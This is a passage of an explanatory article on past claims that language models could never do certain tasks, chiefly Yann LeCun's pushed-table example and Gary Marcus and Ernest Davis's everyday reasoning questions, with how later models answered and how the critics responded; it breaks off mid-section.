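# Claims that language models would never do a specific task, and what their authors said when models did it

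## What it takes for a model's answer to contradict a claim of impossibility

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Since 2020, researchers and critics have said that language models could not, or would never, do certain tasks, such as counting, planning, solving visual puzzles and proving theorems. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the example of saying what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Later models did many of these things. Some of the people who had made the claims conceded, while others replied that they had meant something broader or that the model's success did not count.

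An impossibility claim here is a statement that language models, or a stated kind of language model, cannot or will never do a specific task. Judging whether a later model's answer contradicts the claim requires some knowledge of how these models work and a careful reading of what the person claimed.

### How a language model produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, units of text that are often a word and often only part of one. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the example of "highest", which a model may receive as "high" and "est". Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one to come next. In training it works through real text, most of it from the web and often trillions of tokens in all. At each position an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its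 internal numbers, in the largest models more than a trillion of them) so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₖ given w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Training raises this product for text that people wrote.

To answer a question, the model computes from the question's tokens a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The program usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The model has no separate store of answers, but its parameters can hold passages it has in effect memorised, and developers remove duplicate documents from the training text partly to limit this.

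### What changed between 2020 and 2026

The earliest change was in the size of the models. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train as the first GPT, with little change in design. Bowman adds that a model can consistently fail at a task that a new model, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well.

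Developers also began to train models on human feedback. A model trained only to predict text tends to continue an instruction instead of following it, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens behaviours according to a reward, here based on the preferences of human judges. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) traces chatbots such as ChatGPT to this kind of engineering, together with prompts that draw out more complex reasoning.

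Prompts that elicit a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, matter a good deal for old claims. The network does a limited amount of computation per token, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Writing out the steps gives the model more passes, and each can use the results of earlier ones. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and its successors, are language models further trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, largely on problems in formal domains where the answer can be checked. A reasoning model that fails a problem when its output is kept short can sometimes solve it when allowed to write more.

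Finally, developers trained models on images as well as text, and connected them to other software. In tool use, a model calls an outside program, such as a search engine or an interpreter that runs code the model has written. The code that passes these calls back and forth is called the harness. By 2026 the term "language model" had broadened to include these systems. Van Duijn and colleagues, for example, sometimes use it for text-only systems and sometimes for systems that also process images, code and tool commands.

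### Four kinds of statement

Here is an invented task. Someone folds a square sheet of paper in half twice, punches one hole through all the layers, away from the folds, and unfolds the sheet. How many holes does it have, and where are they? The sheet has four holes. A critic of language models might make any of the following claims.

- A failure report: "In March I put this to the newest model, and it answered two."
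- A claim about today's models: "Present-day language models cannot work out where the holes will be."
- A claim about a kind of system at any size: "No model trained only on text will ever work out where the holes will be, however large it gets."
- A claim about what success would prove: "Anything that can work out where the holes will be must have a world model", that is, an internal representation of how things behave that lets it predict what an action will cause.

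Only evidence about the original model in March, such as a record showing that it had answered four, could contradict the failure report; a later model's answer could not. Yet people quote old failure reports as if they described current systems. For *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a language-technology conference held that year. None examined a model released since the summer of 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. Bowman therefore asks anyone reporting a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

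Using the past tense may not prevent the misreading. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople took scientific conclusions in the past tense to be substantially more general than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. If that carries over to AI, many readers will take "the model failed" to mean "models fail".

A claim that today's models cannot do a task is false if some model that existed when the claim was made could do it. A model released two years later has no bearing on the claim, but later evidence about the earlier models does. Bowman recounts that researchers discovered GPT-3 could use a chain of thought only several months after its broad release, so a statement about what GPT-3 "cannot" do might have been false before anyone could have known. Millière and Rathkopf separate performance, how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, from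 competence, its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A failed test is direct evidence about performance only. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likewise holds that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capability, since something else may explain the failure better. The claim that nobody has yet got a present-day model to do the task is weaker but safer, and a critic can check it.

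A claim that a kind of system will fail at a task at any size is a prediction that later models can refute. The evidence needed depends on the wording. One correct answer from one such model refutes "No such model will ever answer this question." Refuting "No such model will ever answer this kind of question reliably" takes a high rate of success over many new versions of the question. No number of failures can prove either claim, because a larger model could still succeed.

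The prediction that a model will never do a task often rests on a claim about what success would prove. The argument is that the task requires a world model and that models trained on text have none. If such a model does the task by working it out, at least one of these premises is false, but the success does not show which. One observer may conclude that the model acquired a world model from text, and another that counting holes never required one. Deciding between these conclusions requires evidence from inside the network. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish between what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether it causally uses that information, and there is little evidence of causal use.

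Some critics hold that no level of success would prove understanding. Test scores cannot contradict this view, because it makes no predictions about them. Bowman points out that if "meaning" is defined as a relation between language and something outside language, then a translation system trained only on text works without meaning, however well it translates.

### One right answer and a reliable ability

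A screenshot of a single answer is weak evidence of whether a model can do a task unless readers know how many attempts were made. Suppose a model gets the folding question right one time in ten. In twenty independent attempts, it has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of giving at least one correct answer, which an enthusiast can publish. A better model that is right nine times in ten has the same chance of giving at least one wrong answer in twenty attempts, which a critic can publish.

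*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern over many structurally similar items. A single wrong answer may come from randomness in generation, ambiguous wording, or a scoring program that misread the reply.

Robustness is success that persists when someone rewords a question, lengthens it or alters its details. For the sheet of paper, someone could describe the folds in other words, use three folds or punch two holes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure one part of robustness, which they call prompt robustness. They divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. They measure consistency separately, as (2p − 1)², where p is a system's success rate over repeated runs of one task. This equals 0 when the system succeeds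 half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. Because a system that always fails is fully consistent, "reliable" in an impossibility claim has to mean that the system succeeds often and still succeeds when the question changes.

Contamination is the presence of a test question or its answer in a model's training data. Famous examples are especially prone to it, because once a critic publishes a question that models fail, other people quote it and explain the answer, and the next model may be trained on their explanations. Millière and Rathkopf use addition to show why this matters. A system that looked up sums in a giant memorised table would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table, whereas a network that had learned a general procedure would be competent. Both would answer a published sum correctly, but testers can tell them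 apart with new sums that differ from the old ones in more than wording.

### Which system gave the answer

If a model trained on text and photographs gets the holes right, the claim that no model trained only on text will ever do so still stands, because nobody has tested it. But the critic gains little from this. Bowman notes that an argument about training on text alone supports no strong prediction about models trained mainly on text and partly on images, and by 2026 a claim about text-only models leaves out many of the systems people use.

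The other changes raise the same difficulty. A reasoning model is trained differently from its predecessors, so its success contradicts the claim that "no language model will ever do this" but not the claim that "making these models bigger will never be enough". If a model writes a short program that computes the positions of the holes, the model and the interpreter have solved the problem together, and a claim about the unaided model remains open. Van Duijn and colleagues treat this as a choice of what to assess (the bare model, the model with its harness, or the wider environment) and compare it with the view in philosophy that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but the dispute becomes confused when a critic makes a claim about one and a defender answers with evidence about another.

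Someone who wrote "language models" in 2020 may have meant only text predictors, so it would be unfair to read the term in its 2026 sense. But if the original argument was plainly about neural networks in general, it would be equally unfair to let the author narrow the term afterwards.

### Conceding, reframing and disputing

Conceding means saying publicly that the claim was wrong or the bet lost. An author should concede when a system of the kind they named does the task under the conditions they stated. An author who only reported that a model failed has nothing to concede, and one who claimed that models would never be reliable need not concede because of a single lucky answer.

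Reframing means saying that the claim was always about something broader than the example, such as understanding or robustness. It is legitimate when the original text contains the broader claim. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander (2022) defends this reasoning with the example of ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A critic could complain that ELIZA starts the conversation over when greeted in the middle of an hour-long exchange. An improved ELIZA might fix this and still have nothing like real human intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a June 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He argued that new and harder tests are ordinary scientific probing, because no single benchmark settles an empirical question for good. That is a good defence for Pinker's question of whether human language works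 the way GPT-3 does, but it would not help someone who had predicted that no model would pass a particular test.

Even when an author legitimately reframes a claim, a model's later success is evidence against the broad claim if the earlier failure was evidence for it. For example, a reader might think it equally likely that models have or lack a world model, and expect them to fail the folding question with probability 95 per cent if they lack one and 60 per cent if they have one. By Bayes' rule, a failure raises the reader's confidence that models lack a world model from 50 to 61 per cent, and a success lowers it from 50 to 11 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever a failure would raise confidence in a claim, a success must lower it. An author who offered the example as support therefore cannot later call it irrelevant without giving up that support.

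Disputing the demonstration means arguing that the model's success does not count, for instance because of contamination, outside tools or a different kind of system. In the same calculation, suppose the answer had been widely available on the web, so that even a model without a world model would succeed 30 per cent of the time. With the other success rate still at 40 per cent, a success now lowers the reader's confidence only to 43 per cent. Contamination is therefore worth raising when there is some reason to suspect it, and testing the model on new questions can usually settle the dispute. Objections about tools or the kind of system are fair when the original claim excluded them, either expressly or through the argument behind it.

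A weaker objection is that the model did not reach the answer the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any substantive difference from human strategy as a sign that the model's solution lacks generality. If the model's procedure works on new cases, the model has the ability. The objection counts only against the claim that the model does the task as people do. Anyone using it to defend a claim of impossibility would need to have said from the start that the method mattered.

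## Yann LeCun's object on a pushed table

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on neural networks. In 2022, when he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he did not think anyone could make a machine intelligent by training it purely on text. He used the example of an object on a pushed table (*Yann LeCun*, episode 258 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, 58:28 to 58:56).

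LeCun asked Fridman to imagine an object. "I put it on the table and I push the table," he said. He called it "completely obvious to you that the object will be pushed with the table", because it is sitting on the table, but said, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." Even if someone trained the most powerful machine possible, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", he said, "it's never going to learn about this".

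LeCun claimed that no text explains that the object moves with the table, and he predicted that a model trained on text would never learn this, however large it got. Since he set no limit on size or date, a later model's success can refute the prediction.

Taken literally, LeCun's claim about the world's writing was false when he made it. Introductory physics courses often ask how hard a lorry can accelerate before a crate on its bed starts to slip, and in the worked solution, friction carries the crate along. The podcast transcript is now another text that describes this effect. LeCun probably meant more loosely that people seldom write such things down, so a reader would find little about them. That claim is more plausible, and it is enough for his argument.

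### The argument from unwritten knowledge

LeCun gave the argument briefly in 2022 and more fully when he returned to the podcast in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. It goes roughly like this:

1. People do not write down what everyone already knows.
2. Text carries far less information about the world than the senses do.
3. So a system that learns only from text cannot acquire physical common sense. It has to learn from something richer, such as video.

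In 2022 he supported this by pointing to Cyc, a project whose staff have spent decades writing down everyday facts by hand in the hope that common sense would emerge. He thought the project was basically hopeless. But Cyc's failure is weak evidence about language models, which learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, and from far more of it than any project could write by hand.

In 2024 LeCun gave figures for the second premise. A large model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each, or 2×10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated the capacity of the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes per second. Multiplying these gives about 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times as much as the text.

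*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a commentary published soon afterwards, checked these figures. The size of the text corpus seemed about right, but for the optic nerve the commentary cites an estimate of only about 2 megabytes per second for both eyes together. At that rate, the child has seen about six times as much data as the model has read. The commentary adds that the real information content of what the child sees is probably orders of magnitude lower.

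Even if LeCun's figures are right and vision provides far more data than text, it doesn't follow that text contains too little about pushed tables, which his argument requires. His own research suggests that the number of bytes does not settle what a model can learn. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), a group that includes LeCun, tested whether several kinds of model find physically impossible events more surprising than possible ones, a method psychologists use with infants. Models that learned to predict video in an abstract representation, which can leave out unpredictable detail, showed some grasp of object permanence and of the fact that things keep their shape. Models that learned to predict the pixels of video scored closer to chance. Both kinds learned from video, so rich visual data was not enough to produce intuitive physics, and the way the model learned from it made a large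 difference.

Fridman objected mainly to the first premise. He said in 2024 that people may not state that cups fall, but they write jokes about someone knocking one over, and a model that reads enough of these jokes could piece together gravity from what is "between the lines". The same reasoning would apply to the table. A story in which someone shoves a laden table and the coffee slops into the saucers implies that the cups moved with the table and the coffee lagged behind. A model will predict the word "slops" better if its parameters capture some of this. LeCun answered that most of what we learn as babies is not in text in any form.

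This is partly an empirical question, and some of the evidence favours Fridman. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, which was trained only on text. The researchers wrote out a small grid world as text and gave the model a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north". GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole world. It failed when they scrambled the words so that the relations between directions no longer held. So the model had learned from text how directions relate to one another.

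*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a paper in Spanish, cites an experiment with the board game Othello as strong evidence that a text predictor can build a model of a world, at least a toy one. Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves, such as "C3" and "D4". The model was never shown a board, but the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity.

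But models do not learn everything their training text implies. Van Duijn and colleagues also report the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A. It may name a celebrity's parent and then fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. That inference is much easier than working out friction from spilt coffee. Fridman's objection therefore shows that LeCun's conclusion does not follow from his premises, but only testing a model can show whether it has learned a particular piece of physics.

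### What later models answered

The best-known claim that a model has passed LeCun's test is in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay on the pace of AI progress by a former OpenAI researcher. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that LeCun predicted even GPT-5000 would be unable to reason about physical interactions, and that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease a year later". He gives no transcript, and there seems to be no published, dated record of a text-only model answering the table question itself.

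*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* prints an answer from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to a very similar question. In the question, the user puts an ice cube in a glass of water in the bedroom, puts the glass in a black box, and carries the box to the living room. There the user takes the glass out, pours its contents on the floor, puts the glass back in the box, and takes the box to the kitchen. The user then asks where the ice cube is now and where it will be in twenty minutes. GPT-4 answered that the cube was on the living-room floor and would probably have melted there.

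To answer correctly, a system has to infer that the cube moved from the bedroom to the living room, although the question describes that move only as someone carrying a box. LeCun's example relies on the same inference, that an object moves with whatever holds it. Here it applies twice, because the cube moves with the glass and the glass moves with the box. The system also has to recognise that the inference stops applying when the glass goes to the kitchen without the cube. The user seems to have made up the details, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answer, but one answer doesn't show how often it would succeed.

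GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, so its success does not strictly refute the prediction about models trained only on text. But LeCun's own views weaken that defence. In the 2024 interview he called the visual extensions of language models "hacks" and said that such systems do not really understand intuitive physics, in part because nobody trains them on video. Still photographs do not show what happens when someone pushes a table. If the images taught GPT-4 little physics, as LeCun believed, most of what it knew about carried ice cubes must have come from text.

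The closest evidence for a model trained on text alone is indirect. *My Bet* reports that a later version of GPT-3 correctly answered everyday questions that an earlier model had failed, along with similar new ones, but the table question was not among them. This result and the grid-world experiment make LeCun's prediction look wrong, though there is no transcript that would settle it.

### A slow push, a jerk, a ball and some glue

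The right answer to LeCun's question depends on how he pushes the table and what is on it. The only thing that can carry a book along with a table is friction, and friction has a limit. If the table speeds up at a rate *a*, the book keeps up as long as

a ≤ μg

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ measures how well the two surfaces grip each other. The book's weight cancels out. With μ = 0.4, the book starts to slip once the table accelerates at more than about 3.9 metres per second squared.

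| What someone does | What happens | Is "it moves with the table" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the table slowly with a book on it | The book goes along | Yes |
| Jerks the table hard with a book on it | The book slips back towards the pusher and may fall off | No |
| Pushes the table slowly with a ball on it | The ball rolls back towards the pusher | No |
| Jerks the table hard with an object glued to it | The object goes along, unless the glue gives way | Yes |

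The ball is the hardest case. The table drags the bottom of the ball forwards, which makes it spin, so the ball moves forwards more slowly than the table. A solid ball that rolls without slipping or resistance covers two sevenths of the table's distance. If the table moves 70 centimetres and stops, the ball ends up 20 centimetres further across the room and 50 centimetres further back on the table.

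A model that had only learned the sentence "the object moves with the table" would get the slow push and the glued object right but the jerk and the ball wrong, so those last two are the better tests. They also avoid the problem that LeCun's own example is now famous enough to be in training data. A model could pass without giving the two-sevenths figure if it said that the ball rolls back and that what happens to a book depends on how suddenly someone pushes the table.

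### What LeCun said afterwards

LeCun does not seem to have said publicly whether later models changed his mind about the table example. He came closest in the March 2024 interview (at about 1:00:56), a year after the release of GPT-4. He conceded that a model could "probably" learn from text that he cannot get from New York to Paris by snapping his fingers. But he said there are probably "more complex scenarios of this type" that a model may never have encountered and may be unable to judge.

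This is milder than "never". It also reframes his claim, somewhat fairly, since in 2022 he said that text is not enough just before giving the table example. But the example was his evidence for that broad claim, and he did not replace it with a comparable question. The concrete tasks he named in 2024 were learning to drive in twenty hours and learning to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher. These are tasks for a car or a robot, and no written answer could show that a model can do them.

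*Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics* (2024) gave some support to his worry about complex scenarios. It found that models of the time got individual facts about objects right but failed to combine them when they had to place objects in a simulated environment. These were early models, though, and their failures do not show what larger ones could learn.

Later in the interview, LeCun also argued that developers can fine-tune a model (train it further on good answers) for perhaps 80 per cent of the questions people ask. He said the model will still produce nonsense on the "long tail" of unusual questions, which are too numerous for any developer to cover, and that such a system ends up as essentially a giant lookup table. The psychologist Gary Marcus has responded similarly when models answered his examples.

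The long-tail explanation does not fit well with LeCun's 2022 argument. If the information were missing from all text, a model should fail the table question however anyone phrased it. If the long tail is the problem, the model should answer the usual version and fail unusual ones, which would mean that text did supply the information and the model uses it unreliably. Van Duijn and colleagues report the second pattern in another task. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the solution was a likely sentence but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, even though the procedure was the same.

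Fridman asked what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break a model. LeCun repeated that the tail was very long and gave no figure. Without a figure, the argument is hard to test, since anyone who looks long enough will find some question a model gets wrong.

### The argument that errors accumulate

LeCun has also argued that language models must fail at long answers whatever they know. Notes on his keynote at MIT in July 2023, *Objective-Driven AI*, give the formula. Suppose that each new token has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

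P(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model with an error rate of 1 per cent per token has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.00004, of writing a 1,000-token answer without a mistake. It has an even chance of getting through 69 tokens, and halving the error rate only raises this to about 138. The conclusion in the notes is that nobody can fix such models to make them factual.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in 2024. Errors tend to cluster. Suppose nine out of ten answers are on subjects the model handles well and contain no errors, while one token in ten is wrong in the remaining answer. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but about 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers contain no errors.

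The formula also treats every error as final. A model that writes "wait, that can't be right" and redoes a step has recovered, and its chance of being correct goes back up. To see how much this matters, let *c* be the probability, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track. In a long answer, the chance of being on track at any given point then settles at

c / (c + e)

With e still at 1 per cent and c at 10 per cent, this is about 91 per cent, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. LeCun's result is the special case where c is zero. These values are invented, and real errors are messier, but any steady rate of recovery keeps the figure from falling to zero.

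*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post from April 2023, started a long discussion of this point. One commenter thought that chains of thought had already refuted LeCun, since a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. A defender of LeCun replied that the deeper problem was imitation. A model learns from text written by people, so once it makes a mistake no person would make, it has no examples to follow. It continues as if the mistake were true and drifts further from the text it learned from. The defender had GPT-4 play chess against a strong chess program. GPT-4 made legal and decent moves for much longer than its predecessor, then lost track of the board and suggested three moves, all of them illegal.

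That argument is better than the formula, but the defender applied it only to systems that learn by pure imitation. The defender also said that examples of models making mistakes and then correcting them would be one remedy, but thought nobody would ever assemble enough of them. Reinforcement learning has since supplied something close to these examples. A reasoning model practises on its own chains of thought, including those with mistakes, and training strengthens the ones that end in a correct answer. If errors accumulated as LeCun's formula implies, these models should get worse as they write more, but on many hard problems they do better. Writing more also weakens his related complaint that a model spends a constant amount of computation on each token, because a model can use more tokens for a harder problem.

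### LeCun's position in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 LeCun talked less about what text leaves out and more about what he wanted to build. In a Paris talk that February, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn world models from sensory input, learn intuitive physics from video, and can remember and plan. The paper with Garrido is part of the same programme. Besides the video models, the group tested multimodal language models, which take in images or video and reason in text, and these also scored closer to chance. This is the best experimental support for LeCun's view that language models lack intuitive physics. However, it concerns the models of early 2025 and tests whether they notice impossible events in video, which is a different skill from answering a question about a table.

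He has since left Meta and become executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, so his stake in the argument is now financial as well as scientific. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, an interview by a Google executive, he defines a world model as something that takes the state of the world and an action and predicts the next state. With such a model, a system can search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, even in a new situation. He says a "pure LLM" does no search. Some systems search by producing many candidate answers and having a second network choose among them, but he considers these "no longer pure LLMs".

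That is a reasonable distinction, but it makes his criticism apply to fewer of the systems in use. In 2024 he had predicted that systems able to plan their answers would appear within a few years, with a design "extremely different" from that of language models. Six months later OpenAI released o1, which still produced one token after another and differed mainly in its training. LeCun was wrong if o1 counts as a language model that learned to reason rather than as a new kind of system. In his 2026 remarks, he did not say how he would classify a model like o1.

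He also repeated the argument about the long tail. He told Manyika that a model that seemed "amazingly smart" can suddenly appear not to know a very basic notion, because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

LeCun has not softened his language about the physical world. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that today's AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He added that almost none of the systems companies sell as agents can predict the outcome of their own actions.

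*Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), a study published three months later, gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers put GPT-5.1, a model trained on text and images, in control of a robot. When the robot drove forwards and an object left the camera's view, the model correctly inferred where it should now be. In another task, the model had to knock over a toy penguin. After hitting the penguin, it reversed the robot to see whether the penguin had fallen, and struck again if it had not.

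The penguin is weaker evidence of prediction than the object that left the camera's view, because a system can check the result of an action without having predicted it. With the object out of view, the model had to combine what it had seen with its own movement and work out what the world would be like afterwards, which is close to LeCun's definition of a world model. The study was small and used a single model on a few tasks, so it is too limited to establish how reliable the ability is, but "completely helpless" does not describe what this robot did.

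The pushed table fits the same definition. The object on the table is the state, the push is the action, and the correct answer describes the next state. A model that answers correctly about the book, the jerk and the ball is predicting the consequences of an action, though only in words and for a small part of physics. LeCun could still argue that the model cannot use such predictions to plan, or that they will fail in more unusual cases, but neither argument depends on what people have left out of their writing.

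## Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's everyday reasoning questions

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, left a much better record than LeCun, who gave one example and no model's answer to it. In 2020 they published dozens of everyday questions with the answers OpenAI's models gave, so anyone could ask a later model the same questions. Several people did, and Marcus was still answering critics in 2026.

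### Trophies, cookies and lost keys

Marcus published his first list of questions in January 2020, in the Gradient article *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. GPT-2 was OpenAI's 2019 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Marcus typed the start of a passage and let the model continue it. In GPT-2's continuations, two trophies on a table plus one more made five trophies, and four plates with one cookie each made 24 cookies. When the passage described the speaker leaving some keys in a pub and going home, GPT-2 gave the keys' location as "a little tower in England somewhere".

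GPT-2 did well at predicting the languages of people from famous places, such as Greek for someone who grew up in Athens and Portuguese for someone from Rio de Janeiro. Marcus then tried five smaller or less obvious places, and GPT-2 got only Figueres, Spain, right. It answered Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for both Trenton and Cleveland.

When Marcus first posted the number questions on Twitter in October 2019, LeCun attributed the mistakes to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. Marcus added the questions about places, causes and medical advice to show that the problem extended beyond numbers.

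Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test case in an old philosophical dispute. John Locke held that people learn nearly everything from experience, while nativists, including Marcus, hold that minds start with built-in frameworks for objects, space, time and causes. GPT-2 had almost nothing built in, and Marcus concluded that it "has no idea what it is talking about" and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed one such approach, a hybrid that combines learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. It centres on what he calls cognitive models, which other critics usually call world models.

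LeCun thinks that text leaves too much out, whereas Marcus thinks the text is good enough but the network lacks the structure to make sense of it. Marcus called it absurd to excuse GPT-2 because it had never seen a picture, since readers understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" without one.

Marcus's reasons go back to experiments he ran on small neural networks in the 1990s, which he described to the physicist Brian Greene in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* (2026). He trained a network to give back any binary number it received, but showed it only odd numbers. It learned those and copied most new odd numbers correctly, but it failed on even numbers. Every odd number ends in 1 in binary, so the network had never been trained to produce a 0 in the last place. A person would have learned the rule "give back what you got" and applied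 it to anything. Marcus pictures the training examples as a cloud of points, where a network does reasonably well inside the cloud and breaks down outside it.

On this account, a model with more data should get more questions right because the cloud is bigger, but a determined person should still be able to find questions outside it. Marcus therefore had no reason to predict that models would always miscount cookies, and he made no such prediction. The questions illustrated a general claim that the models lacked world models. He wrote of GPT-2 that the experiment had failed "so far".

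### Grape juice, a doorway and a bathing suit

GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 with about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their questions for them. That August, Marcus and Davis presented six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review.

In one question, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway it must fit through, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. In a third, a defence lawyer finds a stain on their suit trousers but has a clean, stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer wore the bathing suit to court and a bailiff showed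 them in. The remaining questions were about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, a present for someone called Jack who already has a top, and lemonade stirred with a cigarette.

Marcus and Davis made stronger general claims in this article than they had in January. They wrote that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more" and that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". The remark about more data is the closest they came to claiming that something was impossible. They were more careful about the individual questions. They took the question about Jack's top from a 1972 doctoral thesis and said that the question "remains outside the scope" of language technology, which is a claim about the systems of 2020.

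Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that rewording a question can produce the right answer. They reported that GPT-3 answers that the grape juice mixture is safe when given a multiple-choice question about whether it is dangerous, but objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

Their full results show how much the wording and settings mattered. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis ran most questions twice, once with the program always taking the most probable next token and once with some randomness. With randomness, GPT-3 said that you would have to take the dining table apart, which they marked as a success. For the lemonade question, the most probable answer was sensible, but their article printed the random one, in which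 the story moves on to the Cremation Association of North America.

GPT-3 had already answered at least two of the six published questions acceptably when the article appeared. This supports Marcus and Davis's complaint that GPT-3 was unreliable, but undermines any reading of the article as a list of things GPT-3 could not do. GPT-3 answered the grape juice question wrong at both settings.

Marcus and Davis said they wrote the questions to be hard, tested them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every question that the game answered sensibly. They did not count how many they dropped. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked researchers not to measure progress with them.

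### Scott Alexander's retest

In June 2022, Scott Alexander had just made a bet with a reader about AI-generated images, and he returned to Marcus's lists to explain his confidence. As he describes in *My Bet*, he typed the old questions word for word into the latest version of GPT-3 and published the answers, shortening some. He also tried a similar question of his own for each one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

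He gave the new model nine questions that GPT-2 had failed and scored it between five and seven, depending on how strictly the answers are judged. It now counted three trophies and four cookies, and gave Greek as the language for Mykonos and German for Hamburg. It wrongly said the lost keys were "in my purse". He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the questions from the 2020 article.

| Question | Newer GPT-3's answer | Alexander's score |
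|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | You take a sip to find out whether it spoils the taste | 1 |
| Table wider than the doorway | Take the legs off the table | 1 |
| Bathing suit in court | Not normally appropriate, but the lawyer could explain | ½ |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | They are at the dry cleaner's | 1 |
| A present for Jack, who has a top | "He will like a bottom" | 0 |
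| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | The ash makes it more bitter, so the speaker pours it away | 1 |

Alexander thought that some of the remaining "errors" were Marcus's fault. GPT-3 still said that the speaker from Trenton spoke fluent Spanish, but Alexander pointed out that Americans who grew up speaking English rarely announce that they are fluent in it. This is a fair point about a system trained to continue text. When he asked what someone from Trenton most likely speaks as a first language, GPT-3 answered English. He also rephrased the question about the keys until a question-and-answer format worked, a practice Marcus and Davis had objected to in 2020, but he did not need the rephrased answers to reach his score.

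His title attributes the improvement to model size, but the retest cannot show that size was the cause, because OpenAI had also trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions. That training may explain some of the better answers.

Alexander allowed that Marcus might still be right that people have some kind of intelligence that these models lack. But he argued that none of Marcus's examples could be evidence of it if the next model got them right within a year or two.

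### Marcus's reply and the offer of a bet

Marcus answered the next day. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granted that for any given example the probability of a correct answer had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He then argued that this changed little:

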